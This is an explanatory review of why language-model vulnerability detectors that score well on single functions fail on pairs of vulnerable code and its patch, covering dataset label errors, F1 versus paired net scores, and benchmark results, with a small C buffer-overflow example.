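# Language models and code vulnerabilities: why detectors that score well on single functions fail to tell vulnerable code from its patch

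## The detection task, the code pair and how answers are scored

Vulnerability detection is the task of finding flaws in software that an attacker could use. Programmers do this by reading code, running programs on hostile inputs, and using static analysers, which check code against fixed rules without running it. More recently, researchers have given the task to language models, neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text and source code. In the usual test, researchers give a model one function, a named block of code that does one job, and the model labels it vulnerable or safe. Some models score well on this test. Their scores drop sharply when researchers pair a function that had a security flaw with its repaired version and count a success only if the model labels the first vulnerable and the second safe. Very often the model gives both versions the same label. Researchers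 disagree about how much of the failure comes from the models and how much from the tests.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and labels

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The program catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier, the CVE ID, and a public record.

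A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a category of mistake. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances, so one CWE can be the root cause of many CVE records. For example, CWE-120 covers any program that copies an input into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, without checking that it fits. An overflow of this kind in one mail server would have its own CVE.

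A patch is the change that removes a vulnerability. It is typically a change to the code, according to *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Developers save changes as commits, the entries in a project's version history. Most datasets in this field are built from commits that fix security flaws.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the standard method for building datasets in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Dataset builders collect security-fix commits from vulnerability databases and bug trackers. They label the earlier version of every function that a commit changed as vulnerable, and they label the later version and all unchanged functions as safe. Nobody has to read the code, so the method yields hundreds of thousands of labelled functions. However, it assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable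 functions, and Ding and colleagues found by manual inspection that this is often false. Some functions change only to stay consistent with the repaired one, for instance because it now has to be called differently, and others change for unrelated reasons, such as spacing. In other cases the flaw is spread over several functions and no single one contains it.

The same commits supply vulnerable-patched pairs, each consisting of a function before the security fix and the same function after it. The two versions can be nearly identical. Ding and colleagues note that many fixes just adjust a buffer size, correct a data type or add a check. Their dataset, PrimeVul, introduced scoring each pair as a unit and includes only pairs that share at least 80% of their text.

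### How a language model acts as a detector

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed five years of papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that nine in ten define the task as a yes-or-no question about whether a single function is vulnerable. Researchers get the answer from a language model in two main ways.

The older method is fine-tuning. Researchers add a small output layer, called a classification head, to a model pretrained on code, then train all the weights together on functions with known labels. The resulting classifier gives each function a score and flags it as vulnerable if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more functions, both vulnerable and safe.

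The other way is prompting, which gives the model instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) uses a typical prompt. It asks the model to act as a security analyst, supplies the function, and requires a first line with the verdict "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", followed by a short justification. Cichoń and Dmitruk sampled three answers for each function and took the majority verdict. Other prompts include worked examples or ask the model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). A prompted model has no explicit threshold, but it still has a flag rate, which is the share of all functions, vulnerable or not, that it labels vulnerable.

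### One copy, five variants

MITRE's *CWE-120*, the entry for the weakness described above, includes an example C function that copies a string into a 24-byte buffer. The function below is similar but takes the length as an argument. Suppose that an outside user controls both `n` and `id`, and that `src` points to `n` readable bytes.

```c
void store_name(const char *src, size_t n, size_t id) {
    char buf[24];
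    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    write_log(id, buf, n);
}
```

This is the *unchecked copy*. If `n` is 500, `memcpy` writes 476 bytes past the end of `buf`. An attacker can often use such an overflow to crash the program, and sometimes to run their own code.

The *early check* is the natural patch:

```c
    if (n > sizeof buf) return;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

The *late check* has the same two lines in the opposite order:

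```c
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    if (n > sizeof buf) return;
```

In the vulnerable variant, the comparison runs after the copy, too late to prevent the damage. The two variants contain exactly the same words, so a detector that only counted words could not tell them apart. They differ in control flow, the order in which a program executes its statements and the branches it takes. A check protects a copy only if every path to the copy passes through the check first and the check rejects the dangerous values.

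In the *wrong-variable check* the order is right:

```c
    if (id > sizeof buf) return;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

This code differs from the early check by one identifier. It limits only `id`, but the number of bytes copied depends on `n`, so an attacker who sends an `id` of 3 and an `n` of 500 still causes the overflow. To see the flaw, a reader has to follow data dependence, the relation between a statement that produces a value and the statements that use it.

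For the *checked caller*, `store_name` goes back to its original text, with no check at all. The only function that calls it is this one:

```c
void handle(const char *msg, size_t len, size_t id) {
    if (len > 24) len = 24;
    store_name(msg, len, id);
}
```

No input can now overflow the buffer. The weakness is arguably still there, since a careless programmer could later add a second caller, but the program has no vulnerability as the CVE Program defines the term, because there is nothing to exploit. Whether the weakness can be exploited depends on the calling context, meaning which functions call this one and with what values. Risse, Liu and Böhme observe that many functions are vulnerable only because a harmful calling context exists.

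The check in `handle` and the early check are both defensive programming, the practice of guarding an operation against inputs that would break it. A guard may reject the input, shorten it or replace it, and it may not look like a check. One mitigation MITRE lists is replacing an unbounded copy function with one that takes a length. MITRE rates this as only moderately effective, because the programmer can still compute the length wrongly.

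A surface cue is a feature that correlates with the label in a dataset but does not make the code vulnerable or safe. Function names, length and coding style can all be surface cues, and so can the presence of a check. For example, a crude detector might label a function safe if it contains a comparison with the buffer's size, and vulnerable otherwise.

| Variant | Check inside the function | Overflow possible | Verdict of the crude rule |
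|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked copy | no | yes | vulnerable (right) |
| Early check | yes | no | safe (right) |
| Late check | yes | yes | safe (wrong) |
| Wrong-variable check | yes | yes | safe (wrong) |
| Checked caller | no | no | vulnerable (wrong) |

The rule correctly classifies only the two variants that would form an ordinary vulnerable-patched pair. A detector can therefore get a pair right without following control flow or data dependence, if the fix adds a check and the detector has learned to associate checks with safe code. Real fixes tend to add code. The patched version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled from several C and C++ sources.

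An added guard can also lead a model to report a vulnerability. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that models often missed the root cause in the vulnerable version, such as unsanitised input, then over-analysed the new guard in the repaired version and reported problems that were not there. A model may treat a bounds check as a sign of careful code or as a sign that the code handles something dangerous, but neither reading establishes whether the check works. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broad evaluation of language models on programming tasks, attributes failures in vulnerability detection to reliance on surface cues, and says that models would have to understand control flow, data dependencies and defensive programming.

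### Three forms of test

In a single-function test, the model classifies one function at a time as vulnerable or safe, and each answer counts separately. The safe functions are usually unrelated to the vulnerable ones. They may come from other files or projects and may differ in length, purpose and style, so a model could use many surface cues to tell them apart.

In an independent paired test, the model judges both versions of a function in separate queries, without seeing one while judging the other. The researchers then score the two answers as a pair.

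A side-by-side test puts both versions in a single query. Gao and colleagues ran their paired evaluation in this form, asking for two labels at once. This is a different task from the independent form, because the model can compare the texts, find the changed lines and pick the version that looks like the repair. Simply guessing that the shorter version is the vulnerable one would be right for 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. The model can't use that rule in the independent form, where it sees only one function at a time.

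Each paired form has four possible outcomes. The abbreviations come from Ding and colleagues, and the digits follow *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025). The first digit is the answer for the vulnerable version, and 1 means "flagged".

| Outcome | Answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct (P-C) | 1, 0 | The model flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the patched one |
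| Both-flagged (P-V) | 1, 1 | False alarm on the patched version |
| Both-cleared (P-B) | 0, 0 | Missed vulnerability |
| Reversed (P-R) | 0, 1 | Both answers wrong |

The pair-correct rate is usually the headline figure, but some of it can be luck. A model that answers inconsistently will sometimes flag one version of a pair and clear the other, and chance alone would make it flag the patched version as often as the vulnerable one. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed rate from the pair-correct rate and call the result the net score. On their pooled pairs, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20.7% of pairs right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7%. But Qwen3-8B reversed 11.2% of pairs and Opus reversed 1.9%, so Opus has the higher net score, 0.158 against 0.095.

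### Precision, recall and F1

Single-function tests normally report other figures. Let TP be the number of vulnerable functions that the model flags, FP the number of safe functions that it flags, and FN the number of vulnerable functions that it clears. Precision is the share of flags that are justified, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

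$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, means little when vulnerable code is rare. PrimeVul's full test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, so a program that always answered "safe" would be 97.3% accurate without finding a single vulnerability. Many papers prefer F1 for this reason. Ding and colleagues also object to F1 because it treats missed flaws and false alarms alike, even though false alarms are the pressing problem for a tool that mostly reads safe code.

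On a set made up entirely of pairs, accuracy equals one half plus half the net score, so Opus's net score of 0.158 corresponds to an accuracy of about 58%. The formula holds because accuracy on such a set is one half plus half the difference between recall and the share of patched functions wrongly flagged. Recall is the pair-correct rate plus the both-flagged rate, and the share wrongly flagged is the both-flagged rate plus the reversed rate, so the both-flagged rate cancels and the difference is the net score. F1 cannot be calculated from the net score alone.

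### A detector that ignores the code

We can see how good these numbers can get without any detection ability by using a detector that flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the function contains, and makes each decision independently. Cichoń and Dmitruk use this detector as their null model, the baseline that a real detector has to beat.

The detector flags the vulnerable version with probability *p* and, independently, the patched version with probability *p*. Multiplying gives all four outcomes:

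$$\text{P-V}=p^2,\qquad \text{P-B}=(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{P-C}=p(1-p),\qquad \text{P-R}=(1-p)\,p$$

Pair-correct and reversed are equal, so the net score is zero for every value of *p*. For F1, take a large balanced set, half vulnerable and half safe. The detector flags the same fraction of each half, so half of its flags are justified and its precision is 1/2. It catches a fraction *p* of the vulnerable functions, so its recall is *p*. Then

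$$F1=\frac{2\cdot\frac12\cdot p}{\frac12+p}=\frac{2p}{1+2p}$$

This expression rises steadily with *p*. The pair-correct rate rises only until *p* reaches one half and then falls back to zero.

| Flag rate *p* | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
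| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.67 |

A detector that flags every function as vulnerable gets no pair right, yet its F1 of 0.67 is higher than the 0.50 of random guessing, which gets a quarter of the pairs right. When Ding and colleagues scored random guessing on PrimeVul's pairs, each of the four outcomes occurred in 22.7% to 26.4% of pairs, close to the 25% that the formulas give.

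F1 also depends on the fraction of test functions that are vulnerable. If that fraction is *v*, the fixed-rate detector's precision is *v* and its F1 is 2*vp*/(*v* + *p*). A detector that uselessly flags every function scores an F1 of 0.67 when half the functions are vulnerable, but 0.05 on PrimeVul's full test set, where *v* is about 0.027. Because the score changes with how many safe functions the dataset builders included, F1 values from differently balanced datasets are not comparable.

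The F1 scores of real models behave much as the formula predicts, even though the models are not fixed-rate detectors. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on six sets of pairs. Across the 42 combinations, F1 had a rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to +1) of +0.86 with the both-flagged rate and +0.16 with the pair-correct rate, and the interval for the second correlation includes zero.

The null model is too generous a picture of real detectors because it treats the two answers for a pair as independent. The two versions are nearly identical, so a real model tends to give both the same answer. Some functions also look more dangerous than others. If the chance of a flag varies across pairs with variance *s*, but is the same for both versions within each pair, the both-flagged and both-cleared rates each rise by *s*, and the pair-correct and reversed rates each fall by *s*. The net score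 stays at zero. A detector that always gives both versions the same answer has a pair-correct rate of zero at any flag rate, and its net score is also zero. A model can therefore fall well short of the coin's 25% without being worse than a coin at telling the versions apart, so the net score is the better measure of whether the patch affected the answers.

### What could explain a failed pair

At least four explanations are on offer for low pair scores, and a single both-flagged pair is compatible with every one of them.

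The model may rely on surface cues, such as a function name or a familiar parsing routine. The two versions in a pair share most of their text, so such a cue appears in both and leads to the same verdict twice. Two kinds of controlled edit can expose this. A semantics-preserving edit, such as renaming a variable, changes the code's text but not its behaviour, so the label stays the same. A label-changing edit introduces or removes a vulnerability, often by changing very little text, as when the early check moves below the copy. A detector that bases its answer on behaviour should change that answer when the label changes and keep it otherwise, whereas one that relies on surface cues may do the reverse.

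The model may instead have a fixed tendency to flag or clear code because of its training, the prompt's wording or the decision threshold. This can look like reliance on cues, but it is a different fault and in principle easier to correct. Pairs with both versions flagged would clearly outnumber pairs with both cleared, or the reverse. Changing the prompt or threshold would shift that balance but hardly change the net score.

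Missing context is the third possible explanation, and it would be a flaw in the test rather than the model. The unchecked copy and the checked caller contain the same `store_name`, so no detector that sees only that function can label both correctly. A pair is decidable if its correct labels can be worked out from the code shown, without callers, type definitions or other files. Whether a pair is decidable also depends on what the labels assume about arguments. If every argument counts as hostile unless the function checks it, both examples are labelled vulnerable, even though nobody can attack the program with the checked caller. If missing context is the main problem, scores should improve when the model also receives the callers, or when the test contains only decidable pairs.

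Finally, the labels may be wrong. If a commit changed only a function's spacing, both versions are safe, and a model that correctly clears both loses the point. Both versions may also be vulnerable, because the fix is incomplete or the function has a second flaw that the commit did not address. A model that correctly flags both then loses the point too. These errors limit the pair-correct rate however much the model improves, and only checking the labels, through expert review or by running the code, can show how low that limit is.

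## Audits of single-function datasets: what a high score can rest on

By 2020, four well-known neural detectors had best published F1 scores of between 73% and 85%. Three of them, VulDeePecker, SySeVR and a system by Russell and colleagues, treated code as a sequence of tokens (words and symbols). The fourth, Devign, represented code as a graph with edges for control flow and data dependence. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested all four on code from real projects, and the scores fell sharply. These detectors are now dated, and none was a large language model, but the reasons their scores fell also apply to language models trained on similar data.

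### Four detectors on unfamiliar code

Much of the original training data was artificial. Juliet, for example, is a collection of generated programs that each demonstrate a known kind of flaw. Chakraborty and colleagues collected 18,169 functions from Chromium and the Debian Linux kernel, 9% of them vulnerable, and called the dataset ReVeal. They also used the data that Devign's developers had released, which is real code from the FFmpeg and QEMU projects.

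When the detectors were run on real code as originally trained, their F1 was on average about 73% lower than the published figures. After retraining on real code, it was still about 54% lower. VulDeePecker's published F1 was 85.4%, but on ReVeal it scored 12.2% as originally trained and 15.7% after retraining.

Duplicate samples were one cause of high scores. VulDeePecker and SySeVR cut programs into slices, which are groups of statements connected to a risky operation, and replace most names with placeholders such as `VAR1`. This can make different pieces of code identical. After this processing, 62% to 67% of the samples in the two detectors' original data were duplicates. A random split puts many of these copies in both the training set and the test set, so a detector can score well by memorizing them.

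Class balance also affects F1, and its effect is easy to mistake for a failure to generalise. On the FFmpeg and QEMU data, where 45% of functions are vulnerable, a program that flags every function has an F1 of 62%. On ReVeal, where a much smaller share is vulnerable, the same program gets 17%. Chakraborty and colleagues had to rebuild Devign from its published description and could not reproduce its reported 73%. Their version scored 57.2% on FFmpeg and QEMU, and 16.7% on ReVeal without retraining. Flagging every function would have produced a similar fall, with a slightly higher F1 on both datasets.

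### Wrong labels and repeated functions

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, audited four C and C++ datasets with different sources of labels, namely BigVul, Devign, D2A and Juliet. BigVul takes its labels from patches linked to CVE records, Devign from developers' commits, and D2A from static analyser warnings that disappear after a bug fix.

Two of the researchers independently read 70 randomly chosen functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset, along with the fixing commit and any vulnerability report. They checked whether the changed lines were related to the reported flaw, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 20% of the labels wrong in Devign, 46% in BigVul and 71% in D2A. Juliet had no wrong labels, as expected of code written to contain a flaw. Nearly half of BigVul's errors came from commits that did not fix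 the reported vulnerability. The others came from unrelated edits, such as style changes, and from cleanup around a real fix.

Croft and colleagues then trained LineVul, a detector based on the small code model CodeBERT, and tested it on the functions they had read. These functions were all originally labelled "vulnerable", so every flag had counted as correct. With the corrected labels, precision on the BigVul sample fell by 50%, close to the 46% of labels that were wrong. LineVul was apparently flagging the mislabelled functions about as often as the vulnerable ones.

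The full BigVul results support the same conclusion. If only 54% of the "vulnerable" labels are right, a perfect detector of real vulnerabilities would have a recall of about 54% when scored against those labels. LineVul's recall was about 77%, with a precision of 92%. It could reach that recall only by flagging many of the mislabeled functions too, so the wrong labels must follow some pattern that a model can learn. LineVul may have learned what kinds of functions developers tend to change in large commits.

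Duplicates can inflate a detector's score, but they do not explain LineVul's high score on BigVul. Croft and colleagues counted a function as a duplicate if the dataset held a near-copy with the same label. By that measure, 10% of functions in Devign were duplicates, 17% in BigVul, 84% in Juliet and 98% in D2A. They removed the duplicates shared between the training and test sets and measured LineVul again with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.14 on D2A and from 0.91 to 0.81 on Juliet, but stayed at 0.83 on BigVul.

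### Why the audits disagree about labels

Other auditors accepted far fewer labels. In *DiverseVul*, Chen and colleagues (2023) judged only 25% of BigVul's vulnerable labels correct, compared with Croft and colleagues' 54%. For Devign, Croft and colleagues accepted 80% of the labels, while Ding and colleagues accepted 24%. Samples of 50 to 70 functions give rough estimates, but sampling error can't explain a 56-point difference.

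Much of the disagreement is about what "vulnerable" means for a single function. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw. They did not check whether anyone could exploit it, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct. The stricter auditors required the flaw to lie within the function itself. For example, Croft and colleagues counted a function that calls a vulnerable one as vulnerable, but Chen and colleagues did not. Chen and colleagues think this largely explains why the two BigVul figures differ.

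The criterion seems less able to explain the disagreement over Devign. Ding and colleagues concluded that many of the dataset's commits do not fix security flaws, even though Devign's developers had hired people to check them. The two teams disagree about facts, and nobody appears to have settled the matter by having both read the same functions.

### PrimeVul and the fall from 68% to 3%

Ding and colleagues designed PrimeVul to avoid these faults. They merged BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, leaving out Devign because of its doubtful commits, and relabelled the functions under two rules. The first rule labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one that a security commit changed. The second does so if the NVD's description of the flaw names the function, or if it names the function's file and the commit changed no other function in that file. If no function in a commit met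 either rule, they dropped the commit. On manual review, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The figure for SVEN, a hand-labelled dataset of about 1,600 functions, was 94%.

A check for duplicates that ignored spaces, tabs and line breaks found no vulnerable test functions in PrimeVul with exact copies in the training data. In the older datasets, this kind of check had found such copies for 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes.

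Finally, they sorted the commits by date. They used the oldest 80% of the data for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and kept all functions from the same commit in the same set. A random split can train a model on a repaired function and then test it on the older, vulnerable version. It can also spread several identical fixes from one commit across the training and test sets.

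Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on each dataset. The last two columns below are estimates derived from their reported accuracy and F1 and each dataset's share of vulnerable functions.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | about 70% | about 65% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | about 2% | about 14% |
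| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | about 12% | about 34% |

StarCoder2's F1 fell from 68.26% on BigVul to 3.09% on PrimeVul. People usually quote this result, but several things changed at once. The effect of class balance is the easiest to separate. About 5.8% of BigVul's functions are vulnerable, compared with 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set. If StarCoder2 had kept the same recall and false positive rate, and only this share had changed, its F1 would have fallen to about 56%. The lower share of vulnerable functions therefore accounts for about 12 of the 65 points.

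The 3.09% F1 also comes from a model trained on one dataset and tested on another, PrimeVul. The model flagged only about 80 of PrimeVul's 25,911 test functions, which is the main reason its F1 is so low. Its precision of 14% is poor, but still about five times the share of vulnerable functions in the test set.

It is fairer to compare that hypothetical 56% with the 18.05% that StarCoder2 scored after training on PrimeVul. The gap of nearly 40 points could come from the new labels, the removal of copies, the split by date or the smaller number of vulnerable examples. Ding and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much each contributed. Croft and colleagues' results make the removal of copies and the split by date less likely causes. Removing near-copies left LineVul's BigVul score unchanged, and its scores did not fall significantly as the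 test data moved further in time from the training data. The labels remain a likely cause, along with the leakage between functions fixed in the same commit.

### What F1 hides when vulnerable code is rare

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (RevisitVD) that a model can learn more than an F1 of 18% might suggest. They split PrimeVul by date within each CWE category and trained five small code models on two versions of the training set, one with the natural mix of about 3% vulnerable functions and one with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. The test set kept the natural mix in both cases.

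| CodeBERT trained on | Recall | False alarms on safe functions | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 11.0% | 1.1% | 14.9% | 54.9% |
| Half and half | 70.8% | 24.5% | 14.7% | 73.1% |

The two versions of CodeBERT have almost the same F1, although one catches more than six times as many vulnerable functions as the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable functions caught and the share of safe functions cleared. It is 50% for guessing and does not depend on how rare vulnerable functions are. After balanced training, the five models averaged 74.4% on this measure, so they can by some means tell vulnerable functions from mostly unrelated safe ones moderately well, even though most of their flags are false alarms.

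Ding and colleagues had also tried to correct for the imbalance between vulnerable and safe functions by making training errors on vulnerable ones count up to 40 times as much. F1 rose a little, but when false alarms were limited to 0.5% of safe functions, the model still missed around 90% of the vulnerable ones. A detector can be much better than chance and still miss most vulnerable functions when so few false alarms are allowed.

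Li and colleagues then collected a newer test set of 25,536 functions from commits made between October 2023 and October 2024. The five models' balanced accuracy fell by about 5.9 points on average. The models may have learned patterns peculiar to PrimeVul. However, noisier labels could also have lowered the scores, because the new dataset labels every function changed by a security commit as vulnerable, the rule PrimeVul was designed to replace.

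On the same new data, larger models without fine-tuning did worse than small fine-tuned ones. The best of the larger models, GPT-4o Mini, scored 62.7%, against 71.3% for PDBERT, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained partly to predict control and data dependencies. CodeLlama-13B flagged every function. GPT-5 Mini, the newest model in the study, did better than GPT-4o Mini on the most recent commits but still scored below most of the fine-tuned models. All of these models are now well behind the most capable ones.

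The study also identified a kind of label error that careful annotation cannot prevent. Many small code models read only the first 512 tokens of a function. In 1,473 of PrimeVul's 5,480 vulnerable-patched pairs (27%), the fix comes after that point, so the model receives the same text twice with opposite labels. Li and colleagues shortened the functions to the lines connected to risky operations and retrained the models on pairs, and performance improved by 4% on average. The problem is worst in long functions. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PrimeVul's training functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of fixes lie entirely outside the first 510 tokens.

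### Counting variables instead of reading code

The models' moderate success at separating vulnerable from safe functions raises the question of how much understanding of code this takes. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) built a detector whose input is not the code itself but 23 numbers for each function, such as the number of local variables, loops, return statements and pointer operations. A ten-minute automated search over standard machine-learning methods found the best way to combine them.

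| Detector | F1 on PrimeVul |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 20.7% |
| 23 code metrics | 20.3% |
| CodeGen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 18.6% |
| StarCoder 2 (7 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | 4.4% |

The difference between the metrics and UniXcoder is well within the variation between runs. The number of local variables alone achieved over 90% of the F1 achieved with all 23 metrics, and leaving out any single metric made little difference. Most of the metrics grow with the size of a function, so they carry much of the same information.

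Bian and colleagues sorted PrimeVul's training functions into five groups by length. In the shortest group, 0.27% of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest, a ratio of about 34. The ratio is 6 for BigVul and 7 for ReVeal, so PrimeVul, which has more careful labels, also has the strongest length cue. Ranking functions by length alone separates vulnerable from safe ones about as well as a fine-tuned CodeBERT does.

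A long function has more places for a mistake, so a link between size and vulnerability is not necessarily a flaw in the data. A security team with limited time might sensibly read long functions first. But size does not identify the mistake, and it is a poor guide to whether a patch has removed it, since patches usually add code.

These baselines show that a detector can reach an F1 of about 20% on PrimeVul without following control flow or data dependence, so that score is not evidence that a language model follows either. The baselines don't show that the language model relies on size, because two detectors with the same F1 can flag different functions for different reasons.

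### Whether a model uses the cue

Weissberg and colleagues tried to close this gap with further tests. They could reconstruct most of the metrics from the fine-tuned models' internal representations, which shows that the models encode them. They also retrained the models' classification heads with the 23 metrics as extra input, and F1 changed by less than 0.14 points on average. This second result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because adding metrics that a model already represents would hardly help, whatever else the model uses.

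In their most direct test, Weissberg and colleagues took the previous and next commits for each function in the project's history and compared the change in the metrics with the change in the model's output. Changes in the metrics explained 42% of the variance in UniXcoder's output changes, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. They call this a causal dependence. But a commit that adds ten lines also changes what the function does, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of size from that of content.

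Some cues that auditors suspected matter less than expected. Chakraborty and colleagues listed variable and function names among the artefacts that the early detectors learned. But when Li and colleagues replaced variables, parameters and strings with placeholders, their models' balanced accuracy fell by only about 1% on average. Removing line breaks, which does not change how most C code runs, lowered PDBERT's by 6.9%. Auditors could not have predicted from the data which edit would do more harm.

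The same limit applies to size. For CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, changes in the metrics explained almost none of the changes in output, although both models were trained on the same data as UniXcoder and scored only slightly lower. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models rely on other simple features, because deeper analysis should have produced better scores. That is plausible, but they did not identify any such feature. An audit can therefore establish that a cue is available in a dataset without establishing what a given detector uses.

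## Paired tests in which each version is judged alone

A paired test removes most of these cues because the vulnerable and patched versions of a function largely share them. PrimeVul (Ding et al., 2024) includes an independent paired test with 564 pairs.

### PrimeVul's pairs and the coin

Ding and colleagues tested five open models they had fine-tuned on PrimeVul, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They prompted the OpenAI models with either two worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step, and also fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The table shows some of their results, with the net score calculated from them.

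| Model | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 0.011 |
| CodeGen 2.5, fine-tuned | 3.0% | 10.8% | 84.2% | 2.0% | 0.011 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.2% | 5.3% | 91.0% | 2.5% | −0.012 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.7% | 13.8% | 77.8% | 2.7% | 0.030 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 0.034 |
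| GPT-4, step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 0.046 |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% | −0.020 |

The five fine-tuned open models labeled both versions safe in 84% to 88% of pairs. Only about 3% of their training functions were vulnerable, so they could keep their training errors low by flagging very few functions. StarCoder2 got 13 pairs right and reversed 7. For the other four models, the number of correct pairs minus reversed pairs was between −1 and 6. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

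Changing the training shifted errors from one type to another more than it reduced them. With heavier penalties for missed vulnerabilities, the share of pairs in which UniXcoder flagged both versions as vulnerable rose from 12% to between 18% and 26%. Ding and colleagues also tried contrastive learning. Their best version, which pushes apart the internal representations of functions with different labels, raised the number of pairs UniXcoder judged correctly from 9 to 13.

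The same kinds of model did far better when fine-tuned and tested on BigVul, the older dataset, getting 23% to 41% of pairs right and reversing the labels on fewer than 4%. On PrimeVul's pairs, those BigVul-trained models got at most 1.2% right. Leakage between BigVul's training and test sets may explain some of this gap, so contaminated data can inflate pair scores too.

In its best result, GPT-4 judged both versions correctly in 12.9% of pairs, well below the 22.7% for random guessing, and Ding and colleagues concluded that it was no better than a guess. That comparison is misleading, because random guessing gives the two versions different answers about half the time and GPT-4 did so for only 120 of the 564 pairs. It was right on 73 of those pairs and had the two versions backwards in the other 47. If the patch had no effect on its answers, a split at least that uneven would occur only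 about 2% of the time. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave different answers even less often, but the split was 29 to 10, which is even less likely to arise by chance.

GPT-4's answers therefore contained a little information about which version was vulnerable, unlike coin flips. A net score of 0.046 corresponds to an accuracy of about 52% on these functions. Replacing all of GPT-4's answers with coin flips would lose that information but nearly double the pair-correct rate.

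### Seven recent models on six sets of pairs

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Cichoń and Dmitruk published a much broader test in September 2026. They ran seven models through commercial interfaces on six sets of pairs, and 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on one of those sets.

Cichoń and Dmitruk drew 200 pairs from each of four sets built from security-fix commits: PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul and JitVul. The fifth set, SecLLMHolmes, has 33 pairs, which its developers selected or wrote by hand. The sixth is Cichoń and Dmitruk's own pooled set of 5,705 pairs, from which they drew 1,000. For half of those 1,000, someone had reproduced the flaw by running the program, so those labels don't depend only on a commit message.

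The results on the 1,000 pooled pairs are below, in order of net score.

| Model | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Net score | Flag rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.217 | 68% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.158 | 63% | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.126 | 79% | 0.661 |
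| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.095 | 60% | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.092 | 88% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.068 | 48% | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.026 | 74% | 0.608 |

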